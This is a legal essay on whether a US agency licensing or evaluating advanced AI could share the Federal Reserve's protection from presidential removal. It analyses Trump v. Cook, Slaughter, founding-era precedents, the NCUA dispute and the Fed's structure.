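President Andrew Jackson thought the bank served the rich at the expense of farmers and laborers. He vetoed a renewal of its charter in 1832 and, after winning reelection, sought to move the government's money elsewhere before the old charter expired in 1836. The charter required the government to keep its money in the bank unless the Treasury Secretary ordered otherwise and gave Congress his reasons. Jackson told Treasury Secretary William Duane to give the order. Duane refused, so in September 1833 Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave it.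 The Senate censured Jackson the next year. Yet Senator Daniel Webster, one of his fiercest opponents, conceded in 1835 that practice had settled the President's power to remove officers, and the Supreme Court relies on that concession in *Slaughter*.

*Cook* says that the bank's independence provoked Jackson and that his victory led to the panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. The Duane affair, which *Cook* does not discuss, shows that this independence gave the bank little protection against a determined President. Jackson could not remove the twenty private directors, but he could fire the official who decided where the government kept its money, and that was enough to cripple the bank. An AGI authority that relied on a department for its computing power or secret information would have the same weakness.

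Thomas accepts that the President did not control the banks, but makes the more basic objection that this proves nothing because they had no governmental power. They could not make rules for other banks or punish anybody. Hamilton himself had defended the First Bank's constitutionality by arguing that its rules would concern only "the disposition of its own property". A President has no constitutional right to run a private company, so a charter that gave him no seats on the board did not take away any of his power. Just Security agrees, and compares the bank to JPMorgan Chase or Amazon. On this view, the First Bank is consistent with the rule in *Slaughter* and so cannot be an exception to it.

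A defender of *Cook* might reply that the comparison with Amazon goes too far because neither bank was an ordinary company. Both held the government's money, and in 1824 Chief Justice John Marshall described the Second Bank as a public corporation with national purposes. Congress could have put either bank inside the Treasury but chose not to. This reply has some force, and it makes the banks decent evidence that early Congresses thought important public work could be done outside the executive branch. But the banks are poor evidence that those Congresses would have thought the same about giving orders to private companies, which the Fed's governors do and an AI licensing body would do.

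### The gap before the Fed

The two banks operated for forty of the 124 years between 1789, when the Constitution took effect, and 1913, when the Fed was founded. According to Thomas, the Fed's designers did not believe they were reviving an American tradition. Paul Warburg, a German-born banker whom Thomas calls its architect, wrote in 1907 that American banking was about as advanced as Europe's had been under the Medicis. His model was the German Reichsbank. In 1910 he and Senator Nelson Aldrich worked out a plan with New York bankers at a meeting whose participants Aldrich swore to secrecy. President Wilson accepted much of the plan but insisted on adding a government board to supervise the system. Warburg later called the result "a most radical change".

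That board is the body *Cook* protects, and Thomas describes it as the second independent regulatory commission in American history, after the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created the FTC the following year, under the same President and with a similar limit on removal, so age alone does not distinguish the two agencies. The Fed's protection has also been inconsistent. Until the 1935 reform, the Board included the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency, both of whom the President could dismiss. Congress dropped the for-cause clause by mistake in 1933 and restored it two years later.

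The Comptroller of the Currency poses another problem for the majority. Congress created the office in 1863 to regulate national banks and at first required the Senate's consent to remove the Comptroller, but it dropped that requirement a year later. So for most of the period between the Second Bank and the Fed, the President could remove the federal official who regulated banks.

Historians disagree with the Court about what the First Bank was for. Just Security quotes the economic historian Richard Timberlake, who wrote in 1978 that nobody intended it to control the quantity of money. Only four banks existed in 1791, and they hardly needed a central bank. Eric Lomazoff, whose 2018 book *Cook* cites, reports that most scholars see the bank's monetary role as an unexpected development after 1791. The bank did gain that role, because it received large amounts of other banks' paper notes and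 could make a bank lend less by presenting that bank's notes and demanding coin. Its first president called it the "great regulating wheel" of the system, a phrase the majority quotes against Thomas. But the bank exerted this influence through its ordinary business, with no legal power to command other banks.

If the bank's monetary role was unexpected, Congress cannot have made the bank independent in 1791 to protect that role. The Second Bank is better evidence of purpose, since by 1816 people knew what a national bank could do to the currency. But the President appointed five of the Second Bank's directors, which weakens the majority's argument.

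Roberts concedes that the Fed is more powerful than the First and Second Banks, and says that it manages "a vastly more complex economy". He sees no reason why a central bank should be "trapped in amber". He focuses on whether the Fed still follows the principle behind those banks, which he takes to be that monetary policy should not be subject to political interference.

### The method of *Rahimi*

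Roberts took this approach from his own opinion in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), which upheld a federal law barring people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders from having firearms. No such law existed in the eighteenth century, so the Court compared it with two older kinds of law. Surety laws let a magistrate require a person he suspected of future violence to post a bond, and "going armed" laws punished people who carried weapons to terrify others. The Court held that the modern law did not have to be the same as these older laws, as long as it rested on the same principle. Judges decide whether it does by asking why the old laws restricted the right to bear arms and how heavily they restricted it.

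In *Cook*, the restriction is on the President's power to remove officers rather than on the right to have a gun. The reasons for the old and modern restrictions are fairly similar, because in both periods Congress wanted to keep politicians from manipulating money. Their severity is harder to compare. The President appoints all seven governors of the Fed, but he chose none of the First Bank's directors and a fifth of the Second's, so in this respect he has more influence now. But if Thomas is right that the old directors had no executive power, the charters did not restrict the President's power over executive officers, so there is no earlier restriction to compare. Just Security likens the Court's reasoning to defending a modern limit on rifles by citing a 1790 law about owning poison.

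The essay also questions whether a method for individual rights belongs in a dispute about the structure of government. *Cook* also cites *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), where the Court used a different method, giving weight to how Presidents and Congresses had behaved throughout American history. That method is dangerous for the majority to cite. If practice over time could justify limits on removal, the FTC would have had a strong case too, because Congress had been protecting regulators from removal since 1887.

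Barrett sees "serious tension" between the two rulings. In *Slaughter*, which she joined, the Court drew from history a rule for every agency that carries out a law against private parties, and in *Cook* it drew from history an exception to that rule. She asks how history can support both, and whether it might allow other exceptions. She cites two law review articles, by Aditya Bamzai and Aaron Nielson (2024) and by Lev Menand (2026), that support her view that the Fed differs from the early banks more than the majority admits.

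One way to reconcile the rulings is to look at the First Congress, which made the Decision of 1789 and chartered the First Bank less than two years later. If that Congress's decisions show what Article II means, both should count. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Cook* makes roughly this argument, describing a long tradition of central bank independence alongside Article II. The argument works as long as the bank was doing something that would otherwise have belonged to the President, which Thomas denies.

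### How broad is the principle?

Whether an AGI authority could claim the exception depends mostly on how generally a court states the principle behind the early national banks. Justice Barrett wrote in her *Rahimi* concurrence that reasonable judges can disagree about how broad a historical principle should be, and warned against stating it so generally that it weakens the right at stake.

The exception may rest on the principle that politicians should not control the creation of money. This reading is closest to the majority's own wording. A footnote in *Cook* also supports it, because the Court declines there to approve new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy. On this reading, a new AGI authority could not claim the exception however Congress designed it, because it would not create money.

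A court could instead say that a national financial institution needs to be beyond political suspicion if people are to trust it. Hamilton's report supports this reading, since he wrote about the confidence that an institution "of this nature" requires. This principle would explain why the Fed may supervise banks as well as set interest rates, and it might also protect the federal insurer of bank deposits. An AGI authority would still not qualify, because it is not a financial institution. Its lawyers could argue that the principle should extend beyond finance, since an evaluation institute is also useless if people suspect that the White House edits its test results. But many agencies depend on trust. Just Security asks why monetary policy should differ from policy on competition, capital markets or telecommunications, and that is hard to answer if the principle covers trust in general.

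The broadest version would cover any power that people in office are tempted to misuse for short-term advantage. AI licensing would easily qualify, since a President might want a quick permit for a supporter's company or a long delay for a critic's. But the FTC's powers would qualify too, and the FTC lost. The Court also knew about the temptation. In his concurrence in *Slaughter*, Gorsuch describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, after objecting to a network host's remarks, hinted at trouble for broadcasters that did not act. Gorsuch still joined the opinion that gives the President control of such agencies.

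A usable principle therefore has to include the Fed and exclude the FTC. The best attempt for an AGI authority might be that Congress may protect officials from removal if their mistakes could do sudden and lasting damage to the whole country. That describes a central bank and a regulator of very dangerous AI, but not most of what the FTC does. The principle is reasonable as policy, but the founders did not act on it outside banking. The most dangerous power they dealt with was military force, and they made the President commander in chief. They guarded against misuse by giving Congress the power to declare war and fund armies, not by protecting generals from dismissal.

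The vote count makes a broad reading somewhat more plausible than the opinions do. Three of the five justices in the *Cook* majority dissented in *Slaughter* and think Congress can protect the heads of most regulatory agencies from removal. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh fully accept both rulings. Just Security describes one possible future in which the Court extends *Cook* to agencies that mainly decide cases, then to communications or energy regulators, until little of the general rule remains. In another, new justices narrow the exception until the Fed itself loses its protection. If the Court's membership stayed the same and the three dissenters supported an AGI authority created in the next few years, it would still need at least two votes from the justices who have just rejected independence for the FTC.

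### Armories, patents and steamboats

An AGI authority could look for an early tradition of its own instead of relying on the banks. *Slaughter* does not rule this out, since the majority mentions functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch" and names the Fed as one example. But the early republic mostly put dangerous technology and strategic assets under people whom the President could fire.

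The clearest case is weapons manufacturing. In 1794 Congress provided for national armories, and the government set up two, at Springfield, Massachusetts, and Harpers Ferry, Virginia (now West Virginia). The President appointed the superintendents, who worked under the War Department, and the statute did not limit his power to remove them. A public AGI project would closely resemble these armories, so the precedent is unhelpful to anyone who wants to protect the project's director from removal.

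Congress had dealt with new inventions even earlier, in the Patent Act of 1790. The Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General examined applications, and any two of them could grant a patent if they thought the invention "sufficiently useful and important". Inventors did not need this board's permission to build anything, so its judgments about technology only superficially resembled licensing decisions. A patent gave an inventor the right to stop others from using the invention. All three members served at the President's pleasure, and Congress abolished their examination of applications in 1793.

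Steamboat inspection is the best parallel for AI licensing. Boilers exploded often enough to kill hundreds of people, and owners had commercial reasons to run them hard. In 1838 Congress required regular inspections and had federal district judges, rather than the President, appoint the inspectors. A year later, in *Ex parte Hennen*, the Supreme Court held that a judge who appoints a court clerk may also remove him unless a statute provides otherwise. The same reasoning would have let the judges dismiss their inspectors. The inspectors are therefore one early example of technical safety officials who did not depend on the President, but they only examined individual boats and certified what they found. They did not write national safety rules.

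The explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress created a much stronger system. Boards of local inspectors now certified passenger steamers and licensed their pilots and engineers. Nine supervising inspectors with technical experience oversaw the boards and met every year to agree on rules. The system looks much like a modern licensing body. The President appointed the nine with the Senate's consent, and Congress gave them no protection from removal. Congress therefore put the officials in charge under closer presidential control when it expanded from inspecting boats to regulating an industry.

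### The boards of the 1790s

Three financial bodies from Washington's presidency come closer to the precedent an AGI authority needs, because they belonged to the government and some of their members appear to have been hard to remove. The dissenters in *Slaughter* relied on all three.

The Sinking Fund Commission, made up of the Vice President, the Chief Justice and three Cabinet members, bought back government debt on the open market. The law professor Christine Kexel Chabot has argued that the commission is a better ancestor for the Fed than the national banks are, since the Fed also buys and sells government securities to carry out monetary policy. Thomas's objection that the banks were private companies does not apply to the commission, which was a public body run by public officials.

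The majority in *Slaughter* gave the example little weight because the President could fire the three Cabinet members at any time and, in its view, remove the other two from the commission. He could not have replaced those two on the commission, but the majority saw no constitutional problem in that because he would still be responsible for the conduct of the remaining members. The statute also let the commissioners buy debt only with the President's approval, which supports the majority's position, although its opinion does not mention this. Because the commission needed the President's consent for its main activity, it is a weak model for an AGI authority that is supposed to refuse him.

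The Mint Board of 1792 has received less attention, but it is the closest founding-era equivalent to an evaluation institute. Its members, who included the Chief Justice and several senior executive officials, met once a year to test whether the country's new coins contained the right amount of gold and silver. If the coins fell too far short, the board reported this to the President, and the officers responsible lost their right to hold office. Congress evidently wanted someone outside the Mint to check its work. The majority dismissed this precedent in the same way, noting that most of the board's members were removable and that the President could have excluded the Chief Justice. The board also differs from an AI institute in that it tested the government's own product, while an AI institute would mostly test those of private companies.

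The Revolutionary War Debt Commission settled accounts between the states and the federal government. The majority and the dissenters read its statute differently, and the majority found nothing in it that limited removal. Hamilton had called the commissioners "distinct and Independant Officers". The dissenters took this as support, but the majority read him as saying only that the commissioners were independent of the Treasury. Just Security counts the commissioners as officials with secure tenure and considers the majority's treatment of the commission and the Sinking Fund unconvincing.

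Madison offers a last piece of founding-era evidence for protected officials. In June 1789 he told the House that the Comptroller of the Treasury, who would settle legal claims for and against the government, had partly judicial duties and should be responsible "to every part of the Government". He proposed a fixed term for the Comptroller, but as the Supreme Court points out, his proposal would still have let the President remove the officer before the term ended.

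### Why late practice counts for little

There are many examples of protected regulators from 1887 onward, but the majority in *Slaughter* gives them almost no weight. Madison thought that a regular course of practice could settle what an unclear provision means, and in the majority's view the debates of 1789 and the conduct of the early Presidents did this for the removal power. The Court in *Myers* had stressed that Congress passed no law to the contrary for the next 74 years. On the majority's theory, later statutes that departed from the settled meaning violated the Constitution, however many Congress passed and Presidents signed. Roberts rejects what he calls a "practice-makes-perfect theory" of congressional power, and says that no branch can acquire another's powers by "adverse possession", the rule that someone who occupies land for long enough may come to own it.

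This explains why the Fed's supporters needed the First Bank. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 would have carried no more weight than the FTC Act of 1914, but the First Bank was chartered in 1791, when, in the majority's view, the Constitution's meaning was being settled.

The theory is very unfavorable for AI, because the technology is new and so are nearly all the government's methods for dealing with such risks. The closest precedent in subject matter is the Atomic Energy Commission, whose members were protected from at-will removal and ran the production of nuclear weapons. From 1954 they also licensed private reactors, so the commission combined the roles that a public AGI project and an AGI licensing body would have. But Congress created it 157 years after the Decision of 1789 and only eleven years after *Humphrey's Executor*.

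## Monetary policy as the limit of the exception

In *Cook*, Roberts treated the early national banks as evidence that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. The exception's scope therefore depends on what counts as monetary policy, and on how much other work the Federal Reserve can do before its governors lose their protection from removal. This matters for AI because Congress might give power over AI to the governors, whom the President already cannot dismiss at will, instead of creating a new agency.

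### What monetary policy is

Monetary policy is how a central bank controls the amount of money and credit in an economy and the cost of borrowing. The Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, and the Fed buys and sells government securities to influence other rates. When rates fall, households and companies borrow and spend more, which tends to raise employment and eventually prices. Higher rates have the opposite effect. Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates.

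The seven governors also regulate banks. Their examiners inspect banks' loans, and the Board writes rules on how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses. It can punish banks and bankers that break the rules. The Supreme Court describes the Committee as setting monetary policy and the Board as supervising the system, but the two jobs overlap. For example, Congress has given the Board power to set how much of its customers' deposits a bank must hold back. This reserve requirement binds private companies and is also a way of controlling how much they lend. Congress has also given the Board power to cap the fee that a shop pays when a customer uses a debit card, a binding rule that has almost nothing to do with the money supply.

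### Footnote 6

Roberts dealt with the Board's regulatory work in one sentence, in footnote 6 of *Cook*. The Court upheld the Fed "with its existing enforcement authorities" but did "not suggest" that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", meaning only weakly or remotely connected to it. The Court gave no example of such a power and no test for identifying one.

The Court withheld approval of such an addition without holding it unconstitutional. A later court could therefore uphold it or strike it down, but a lawyer defending it would get little help from *Cook*. The footnote covers every power that the Board held on 29 June 2026, however it relates to monetary policy, while a power that Congress adds later may need a real connection to monetary policy.

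Thomas thought the Board's old powers already made the exception impossible to defend. The original act of 1913 let the Board write rules for commercial banks, examine their papers, fix charges for clearing checks and impose penalties. Congress later let it regulate bank holding companies and some nonbank financial companies, and authorize people to act as law enforcement officers. The Board also bans individuals from working in banking, and anyone who defies a ban faces civil and criminal penalties. According to Thomas, it has issued many such orders since the district court restored Cook to her seat. All of this is executive power under the test the Court announced the same day for the FTC, and Thomas pointed out that the majority never denied it.

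Barrett asked whether all the Board's existing regulatory powers have the necessary connection to monetary policy, and whether the Court has "grandfathered" any that do not, allowing them only because they already existed. She observed that the majority did not answer.

An AI authority's claim to the exception would depend heavily on how the exception applies to the Federal Reserve's regulation of debit-card fees. If that regulation qualifies because it is close enough to monetary policy, the required connection can be very loose, and some powers over AI might also qualify. If the Court has merely grandfathered it, it would not support a claim for a new power over AI.

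Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* offers a more practical explanation for the footnote. A governor protected only for her work on monetary policy would have hardly any protection, because a President who disliked her vote on interest rates could dismiss her and cite her views on bank regulation. The Board's existing powers may therefore keep their protection simply because the same seven people also set monetary policy. That reasoning would support protecting AI powers housed at the Fed, since the governors would use those too. But it would also cover anything else Congress gave the Board, which the end of the footnote seems meant to prevent. The word "existing" best fits a grandfathering reading, in which only the powers the Board already has are protected, and that reading is the least helpful for AI.

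Brookings also raises a problem that none of these readings fully solves. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervise banks alongside the Fed but have no part in monetary policy. Bank capital rules affect how much banks lend, so they are arguably closely connected to monetary policy. But the rules have the same effect when the other two agencies apply them, so the connection would seem to protect those agencies too. The most plausible answer is that a connection to monetary policy never protects an agency by itself and only allows a central bank to keep related work. If so, an AGI authority outside the Fed could not rely on such a connection, however strong.

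### The White House's own line

The Trump administration had drawn a different line more than a year before *Cook*, in Executive Order 14215 of February 2025. The order extended White House control over independent agencies. It required them to submit important rules for review before publication and required officials to follow the President's and the Attorney General's reading of the law. It exempted the Fed's conduct of monetary policy but applied to the Board's supervision and regulation of financial institutions.

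The Court did not rule on this order in *Cook*, and the two can both stand because the order concerns directing governors and *Cook* concerns firing them. They would conflict if a governor refused to submit a rule for review and the President dismissed her for it. The administration accepted in *Cook* that a policy disagreement is not a cause for removal, but it could argue that disobeying an order is more than a policy disagreement. The governor could reply that the Court asks whether a charge truly shows unfitness for the office or is an attempt to get a "more congenial" replacement.

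The order shows that protection from removal would not by itself keep the White House out of AI regulation. If the Board wrote rules on how banks may use AI, the administration would expect to review them. Read literally, the order would not cover a Fed program for licensing AI developers, because most developers are not financial institutions and licensing them is not bank supervision. The President could amend the order to cover it.

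### Other financial regulators

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it made the Bureau part of the Federal Reserve System and funded it from the Fed's earnings, but the Court still struck down the director's for-cause protection in *Seila Law*. The Fed's governors did not run the Bureau, so the case does not settle what happens when Congress gives a power to the governors themselves. But it shows that an AI bureau with its own director would gain little protection from being part of the Fed.

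A year later, in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court also struck down the removal protection for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the companies that back much of the US mortgage market. It did so despite the agency's importance to credit. Both agencies had a single head, which at the time distinguished them from multimember boards, but that distinction matters much less after *Slaughter*.

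Two fired members of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) have made the most developed attempt to share the Fed's exception. The NCUA charters and supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their depositors, and insures the deposits of more than 143 million members. In April 2025 Trump dismissed Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka, the two Democrats on its three-member board. Judge Amir Ali ruled in July that the President needed cause to remove them, and they attended a board meeting two days later, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Reinstated Democratic NCUA Board Members Fired by Trump Return to Work* (2025). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in August.

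Their case has a weakness unrelated to the Fed, which is that the NCUA's statute contains no for-cause clause. From 1970 a single Administrator ran the agency and served at the President's pleasure. In 1976 President Ford removed the Administrator, Herman Nickerson, without cause, shortly after Nickerson had told a Senate subcommittee about the risks of having no security in office. Two years later Congress created the present board, gave its members six-year terms and deleted the words about the President's pleasure, but set no new standard for removal. CU Times' *Lawsuit Over NCUA Firings Heats Up* (2025) reports that the government relied on *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2025, to argue that the President is free to remove members when the statute is silent.

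In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, Harper and Otsuka (2025) asked the Supreme Court to hear their case alongside *Slaughter*. They argued that the NCUA does for credit unions what the Fed does for banks, because its Central Liquidity Facility lends to credit unions in an emergency. They also traced credit unions back to English "friendly societies", clubs whose members pooled savings to help one another. They argued that a 1793 act of Parliament put these societies under officials whom the Crown could not dismiss without cause.

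This history partly answers Thomas's objection that the national banks were private companies, because the English officials of 1793 were public regulators with security in office. But they served a monarchy whose powers differed from the President's, and the dissent's similar evidence from England did not persuade the majority in *Slaughter*. The American part of the history is worse for Harper and Otsuka, because the President could remove the first head of the modern NCUA at will.

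The Supreme Court declined on 24 November 2025 to take the case early (Law360, *Harper v. Bessent*, 2025), which left the D.C. Circuit free to act after *Slaughter* (American Banker, *SCOTUS denies petition to immediately hear NCUA board case*). When the two rulings came in June 2026, opinions differed on what they meant for the NCUA. ABA Banking Journal's *Supreme Court rejects effort to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026) said that *Slaughter* could affect the makeup of the board. *A New Era of Presidential Authority*, from the industry's trade group, America's Credit Unions, concluded that the ruling "all but ends" the challenge, but a vice president of the same group was waiting to see how judges would apply both rulings (CUSO Magazine, *Harper and Otsuka Challenge Still on Hold; Crews Vote Coming This Week*).

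Within days the fired members signaled that they would keep seeking reinstatement (Hill, 2026, *Fired NCUA Democrats Say Slaughter Ruling Is On Their Side*). The Justice Department replied in September that Congress had set no limit on removal and that the NCUA is not analogous to the Fed (Perera, 2026, *DOJ Says Fired NCUA Members Aren't Like Fed Officials*). The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 17 November 2026. The judges explored how far the two agencies overlap (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members*). No court appears to have extended the exception to another agency.

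The NCUA's claim looks weak under the reasoning of *Cook*. The agency does not set interest rates for the economy. It caps the interest that federal credit unions may charge, at 18% according to American Banker, but that protects the customers of one kind of lender. Its emergency lending is more comparable to the Fed's, except that the Central Liquidity Facility has to raise the money it lends, while the Fed can create it.

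If the D.C. Circuit decides the case on the statute's silence, the ruling will clarify little about the exception, though it would give anyone drafting an AI bill a reason to include an explicit for-cause clause. If the fired members win because of the NCUA's role in emergency lending and deposit insurance, the exception would widen from monetary policy to financial stability but still not cover an AGI authority. If they lose because the NCUA is too unlike the Fed, a court would find it very hard to explain why a body that tests or licenses AI models is more like the Fed.

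### Three powers over AI that Congress might give the Fed

Supervising how banks use AI would be the safest addition, because the Board largely has that power already. In 2011 the Board and the Comptroller's office issued guidance on how banks should test and control their quantitative models. Examining whether a bank understands the AI system that approves its loans is similar work. If Congress required such examinations by statute, the Board could defend the statute as a more detailed version of an existing authority, and could add that faulty lending models affect the supply of credit. Brookings expects the five justices of the *Cook* majority to side with the Fed if a bank argued that a future Fed regulation needed presidential oversight.

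This power would give the Board little control over AI development, however. The Board could tell a bank to stop using a model, and federal law already lets regulators examine some services that outside companies provide to banks. A developer that wanted banks as customers would have a reason to cooperate. But the Board could not stop that developer from training a more dangerous model or selling it to customers other than banks. If the Board required banks to buy only from developers that had passed tests for biological weapons risk, it would be using bank supervision for a purpose that has little to do with banks, and the footnote's warning would start to apply.

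It is less certain whether the exception would cover a power to limit AI systems that could destabilize markets. Suppose that many investment funds trade with similar AI systems, which all react to a piece of news by selling the same bonds. Prices collapse, lenders demand their money back, and the Fed has to lend heavily to prevent a panic. The Supreme Court majority's account of the Fed's purpose includes preventing panics, since it blamed the panics before 1913 partly on the lack of a central bank.

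Such a power's connection to monetary policy would depend on whom it regulated. Since 1934 the Board has limited how much investors can borrow to buy shares. A rule restricting bank loans to funds with untested trading systems would resemble those limits, because it would also work through credit. An order to a fund to switch off its trading system would be less closely connected to monetary policy. Brookings considers a similar case, in which Congress lets the Fed regulate hedge funds. It finds that the effect on credit is an argument for protection from removal, but it reaches no clear answer. The connection would be hardest to defend for an order to the developer of a general-purpose model, since the developer neither lends nor trades. The government would also point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission polices markets and has no comparable exception.

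Licensing the training of frontier models in general is almost certainly too far from monetary policy. The usual reasons for requiring a license are that a model might escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Refusing a license for these reasons would affect the economy only incidentally, if at all. General licensing is therefore probably among the clearest cases excluded by the words "attenuated from monetary policy".

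### Could controlling AGI be monetary policy?

Supporters of Fed licensing could try to supply the missing connection by arguing that controlling AGI is effectively monetary policy. If companies adopted AGI quickly, many people might lose their jobs within a few years, the price of many services might fall, and heavy borrowing for data centers might push up interest rates. Congress told the Fed to look after employment, prices and long-term interest rates, and an official who decided how fast AGI spread might affect all three more than any vote on interest rates would.

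The economic premise could well be right, but the argument relies on defining monetary policy only by its goals. The Federal Reserve Act also specifies how the Fed should pursue those goals, by maintaining "long run growth of the monetary and credit aggregates", the total amounts of money and lending. Refusing a training permit does not directly change either. The Fed also routinely responds to things it does not control. When a war makes oil expensive, the Committee may raise interest rates to contain inflation, without any power to license oil wells. It could respond to AGI in the same way. If interest rates proved useless against mass unemployment caused by AI, Congress would have a reason to find another tool, but that would not make the other tool monetary policy.

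The argument would also extend the exception to far too many powers. Taxes, tariffs, the minimum wage, immigration rules and permits for power plants all affect employment or prices. Under it, Congress could give any of them to the Fed's governors and put them beyond the President's control. If a large effect on prices were enough by itself, Congress would not even need to use the Fed. The FTC blocks mergers partly because they would raise prices, and the National Labor Relations Board deals with disputes that affect wages. But the Court has ruled against fired officials from both agencies.

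A defender might limit the argument to technologies with an exceptionally large effect on the whole economy, which would exclude most of what the FTC does but not federal taxes and spending. The threshold would also be hard to apply, because a licensing body has to decide before a model is trained, when economists can only guess at its effects. The majority in *Cook* based the exception on a particular history of politicians tampering with money, not on the size of the Fed's influence.

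Congress could instead let the Fed restrict AI only where a system threatened employment or price stability. This would fit the Fed's mandate better, but it would leave out weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers most current AI bills address. The governors would also have to decide how many jobs a new technology may displace and how quickly. Judges who regard the FTC's choices as political would probably regard that decision as political too.

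### What would happen to the Fed

If Congress gave the governors a licensing power anyway, a developer denied a permit could sue, arguing that officials with unconstitutional protection from removal had made the decision. Or a President could fire a governor over an AI license and defend the dismissal in court. Brookings asks whether the Fed would then be vulnerable again, despite the footnote meant to protect it, and leaves the question open.

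If the Court struck only the removal clause, as it usually does, the President could dismiss the people who set interest rates, the outcome Roberts and Kavanaugh most wanted to avoid. Kavanaugh described the choice as between governors whom the President can remove only for cause and governors whom he can remove at will. That leaves little room for a governor who is protected when setting interest rates but not when using the new AI power. A court could avoid the problem by striking the AI power and leaving the Fed as it was in June 2026. This seems more likely, since the new statute would have caused the conflict.

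The governors would then keep their protection and lose the power over AI, the reverse of what would probably happen to a separate AGI authority. Until the courts decided, investors would have to consider that a dispute over an AI license could end the independence of monetary policy. Members of Congress who want strict rules for AI may not think that risk is worth taking.

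## The Federal Reserve's partly private structure

If giving the Fed power over AI would endanger the Fed, Congress could try to copy its design instead. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court called the Fed "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" before mentioning the early national banks. Congress can give a new agency almost any structure, though not a history that goes back to 1791. If structure is part of what protects the Fed's governors from removal, an AGI authority with private shareholders, outside votes and its own income might receive the same protection.

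### What "quasi-private" could mean

The Court did not explain the phrase, but the most natural reading is that it refers to ownership. Nationally chartered banks must buy shares in the Federal Reserve Bank for their region, and state-chartered banks can choose to. In 1928 the Supreme Court described the Reserve Banks as "private corporations in which the government has an interest", words that Thomas quotes in *Cook*. In *Lewis v. United States* (1982), a man injured by a Reserve Bank's vehicle tried to sue the federal government, and an appeals court held that the bank was not a federal agency for that purpose.

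But these shares carry few of an owner's usual rights. A bank cannot sell or borrow against them. Congress limits the dividend, and the Reserve Banks send most of their remaining profit to the Treasury.

The phrase could also refer to private influence over policy. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. Its member banks elect six of them, three to represent the banks and three to represent the public, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. The six directors who do not represent banks choose the Reserve Bank's president, subject to the Board's approval. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress excluded the three who represent the banks from this choice. New York's president always has a vote on the Federal Open Market Committee, and the other eleven presidents take turns filling four other seats.

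The Fed's funding is another possible basis for the exception. Its income is mainly interest on the securities it owns, and the Board covers its own costs by charging the Reserve Banks. Congress could easily fund an AGI authority in a similar way, but such arrangements are not unusual. Premiums from banks fund the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Fed. The Supreme Court made the Bureau's director removable at will in 2020 and upheld the Bureau's funding in 2024, so a budget outside the annual appropriations process does not protect an agency's head from dismissal.

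The Fed's private features also belong mostly to the Reserve Banks, not to the Board of Governors, where Lisa Cook sits. Thomas distinguishes the two in the opening paragraph of his dissent and calls the Board "a federal executive agency". Shareholders don't vote for governors, and federal law forbids governors to own bank stock. An appeals court treated the Board as a government agency in 1983, and the Fed's website describes it as one. Just Security argues that the modern counterparts of the First Bank are the twelve Reserve Banks, which, unlike the Board, can lend money and buy assets.

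A defender of the *Wilcox* phrase could reply that the system works as a whole, which is a good practical reason for protecting the governors but does not make them private. If the President could replace governors at will, his appointees could remove Reserve Bank presidents who voted against his wishes, and the private side would soon lose its independence too.

### How *Cook* uses the structure

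The term "quasi-private" appears only once in the *Cook* opinions, in Kavanaugh's concurrence, where he quotes the government's lawyer. The lawyer had repeated the *Wilcox* description to explain why the administration was not challenging the governors' protection from removal. Just Security suggests that Roberts dropped the word because he and many of his colleagues have long scorned "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" power. In *Slaughter*, he stated the test for executive power with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

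In *Cook*, Roberts used the Fed's structure to interpret the word "cause". The administration had argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that the word covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the job. The Supreme Court rejected both definitions and looked at the nature of the office, as state courts had done in removal cases more than a century ago. Roberts pointed out that the Fed sets its own budget, consists largely of privately owned banks and makes policy partly through their representatives. He inferred that Congress wanted to keep it at a distance from ordinary politics, and that this called for "a substantial threshold" for cause. Courts must now consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

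That reasoning concerns what Congress meant in the Federal Reserve Act. Eight pages later, Roberts turns to whether the Constitution allows Congress to protect governors from removal at all, and relies on the early banks and on monetary policy. He does not mention the modern Fed's shareholders or budget.

A lawyer for a chartered AI corporation could object that private control is part of that history, since Hamilton thought it essential to the First Bank. But a rule requiring private control would exclude the Fed's governors, the officials the Court was protecting.

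A partly private structure could still help an AGI authority if its for-cause removal clause were valid for another reason, such as the authority having no executive power. A court might then treat the authority's separate budget and outside members as signs that Congress wanted a high threshold for cause. That argument would be weaker if the authority depended on yearly appropriations and the White House chose its whole board.

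### The Reserve Bank presidents' votes

Congress would also copy a constitutional problem. Under the Appointments Clause in Article II, the President nominates the most senior officials, called principal officers, and the Senate confirms them. For inferior officers, Congress may give the appointment power to the President alone, the courts or department heads. The clause does not list Reserve Bank directors among those who may appoint officers, yet they choose their banks' presidents, who help set interest rates for the whole country.

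Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Fed governor, argued in *The Federal Reserve and the Constitution* (2024) that the presidents are the Committee's most vulnerable members. He noted that they are not employees of the US government. If a court decided that they were principal officers, their presence on the Committee would be unconstitutional, because the President did not appoint them and the Senate did not confirm them.

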